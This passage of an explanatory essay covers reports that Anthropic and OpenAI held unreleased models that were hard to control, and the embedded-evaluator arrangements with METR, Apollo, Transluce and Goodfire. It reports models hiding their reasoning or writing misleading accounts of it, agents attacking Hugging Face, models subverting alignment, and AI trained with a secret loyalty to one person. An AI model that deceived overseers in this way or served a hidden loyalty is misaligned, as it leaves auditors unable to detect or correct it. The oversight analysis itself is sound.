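By late 2026, the largest AI companies already had some exclusive access to advanced AI. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely, and the companies had found them hard to control in tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

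Employees and outside researchers were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from criminals with superhuman hacking tools but would also make access more exclusive, one of the three dangers Davidson and colleagues describe. In Project Glasswing, a company had already chosen which organizations got a powerful model first. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

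Nothing in Mills's report suggests that anyone at either company was planning a coup. The unreleased models were not yet smarter than people in virtually every field, and neither company had a monopoly like Project Prometheus's, since at least two companies were near the front. But some sources said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. If that continues, auditors will have more trouble detecting a secret loyalty by reading what a model writes as it works.

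### Evaluators inside the companies

The main new check is to let outsiders work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company uses the model internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did so long before such a test would have happened.

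On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help criminals or competitors. The evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report.

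METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears directly on how soon an executive could do without human researchers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence left out, but readers have to trust its judgment of that evidence.

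OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A secret loyalty would spread in much the same way, but Apollo is looking for models that subvert alignment, not for executives who order them to. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

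OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations for OpenAI's pilot but concludes that the pilot does not keep this promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also calls the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had described.

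Even employee-level access gives evaluators no power to intervene. When Anthropic first promised to bring in evaluators such as METR, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that METR had too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. Bank supervisors have the legal power to order a bank to change what it is doing. An evaluator who discovered that an executive was training AI to obey one person could warn the public, but could not order the company to stop.
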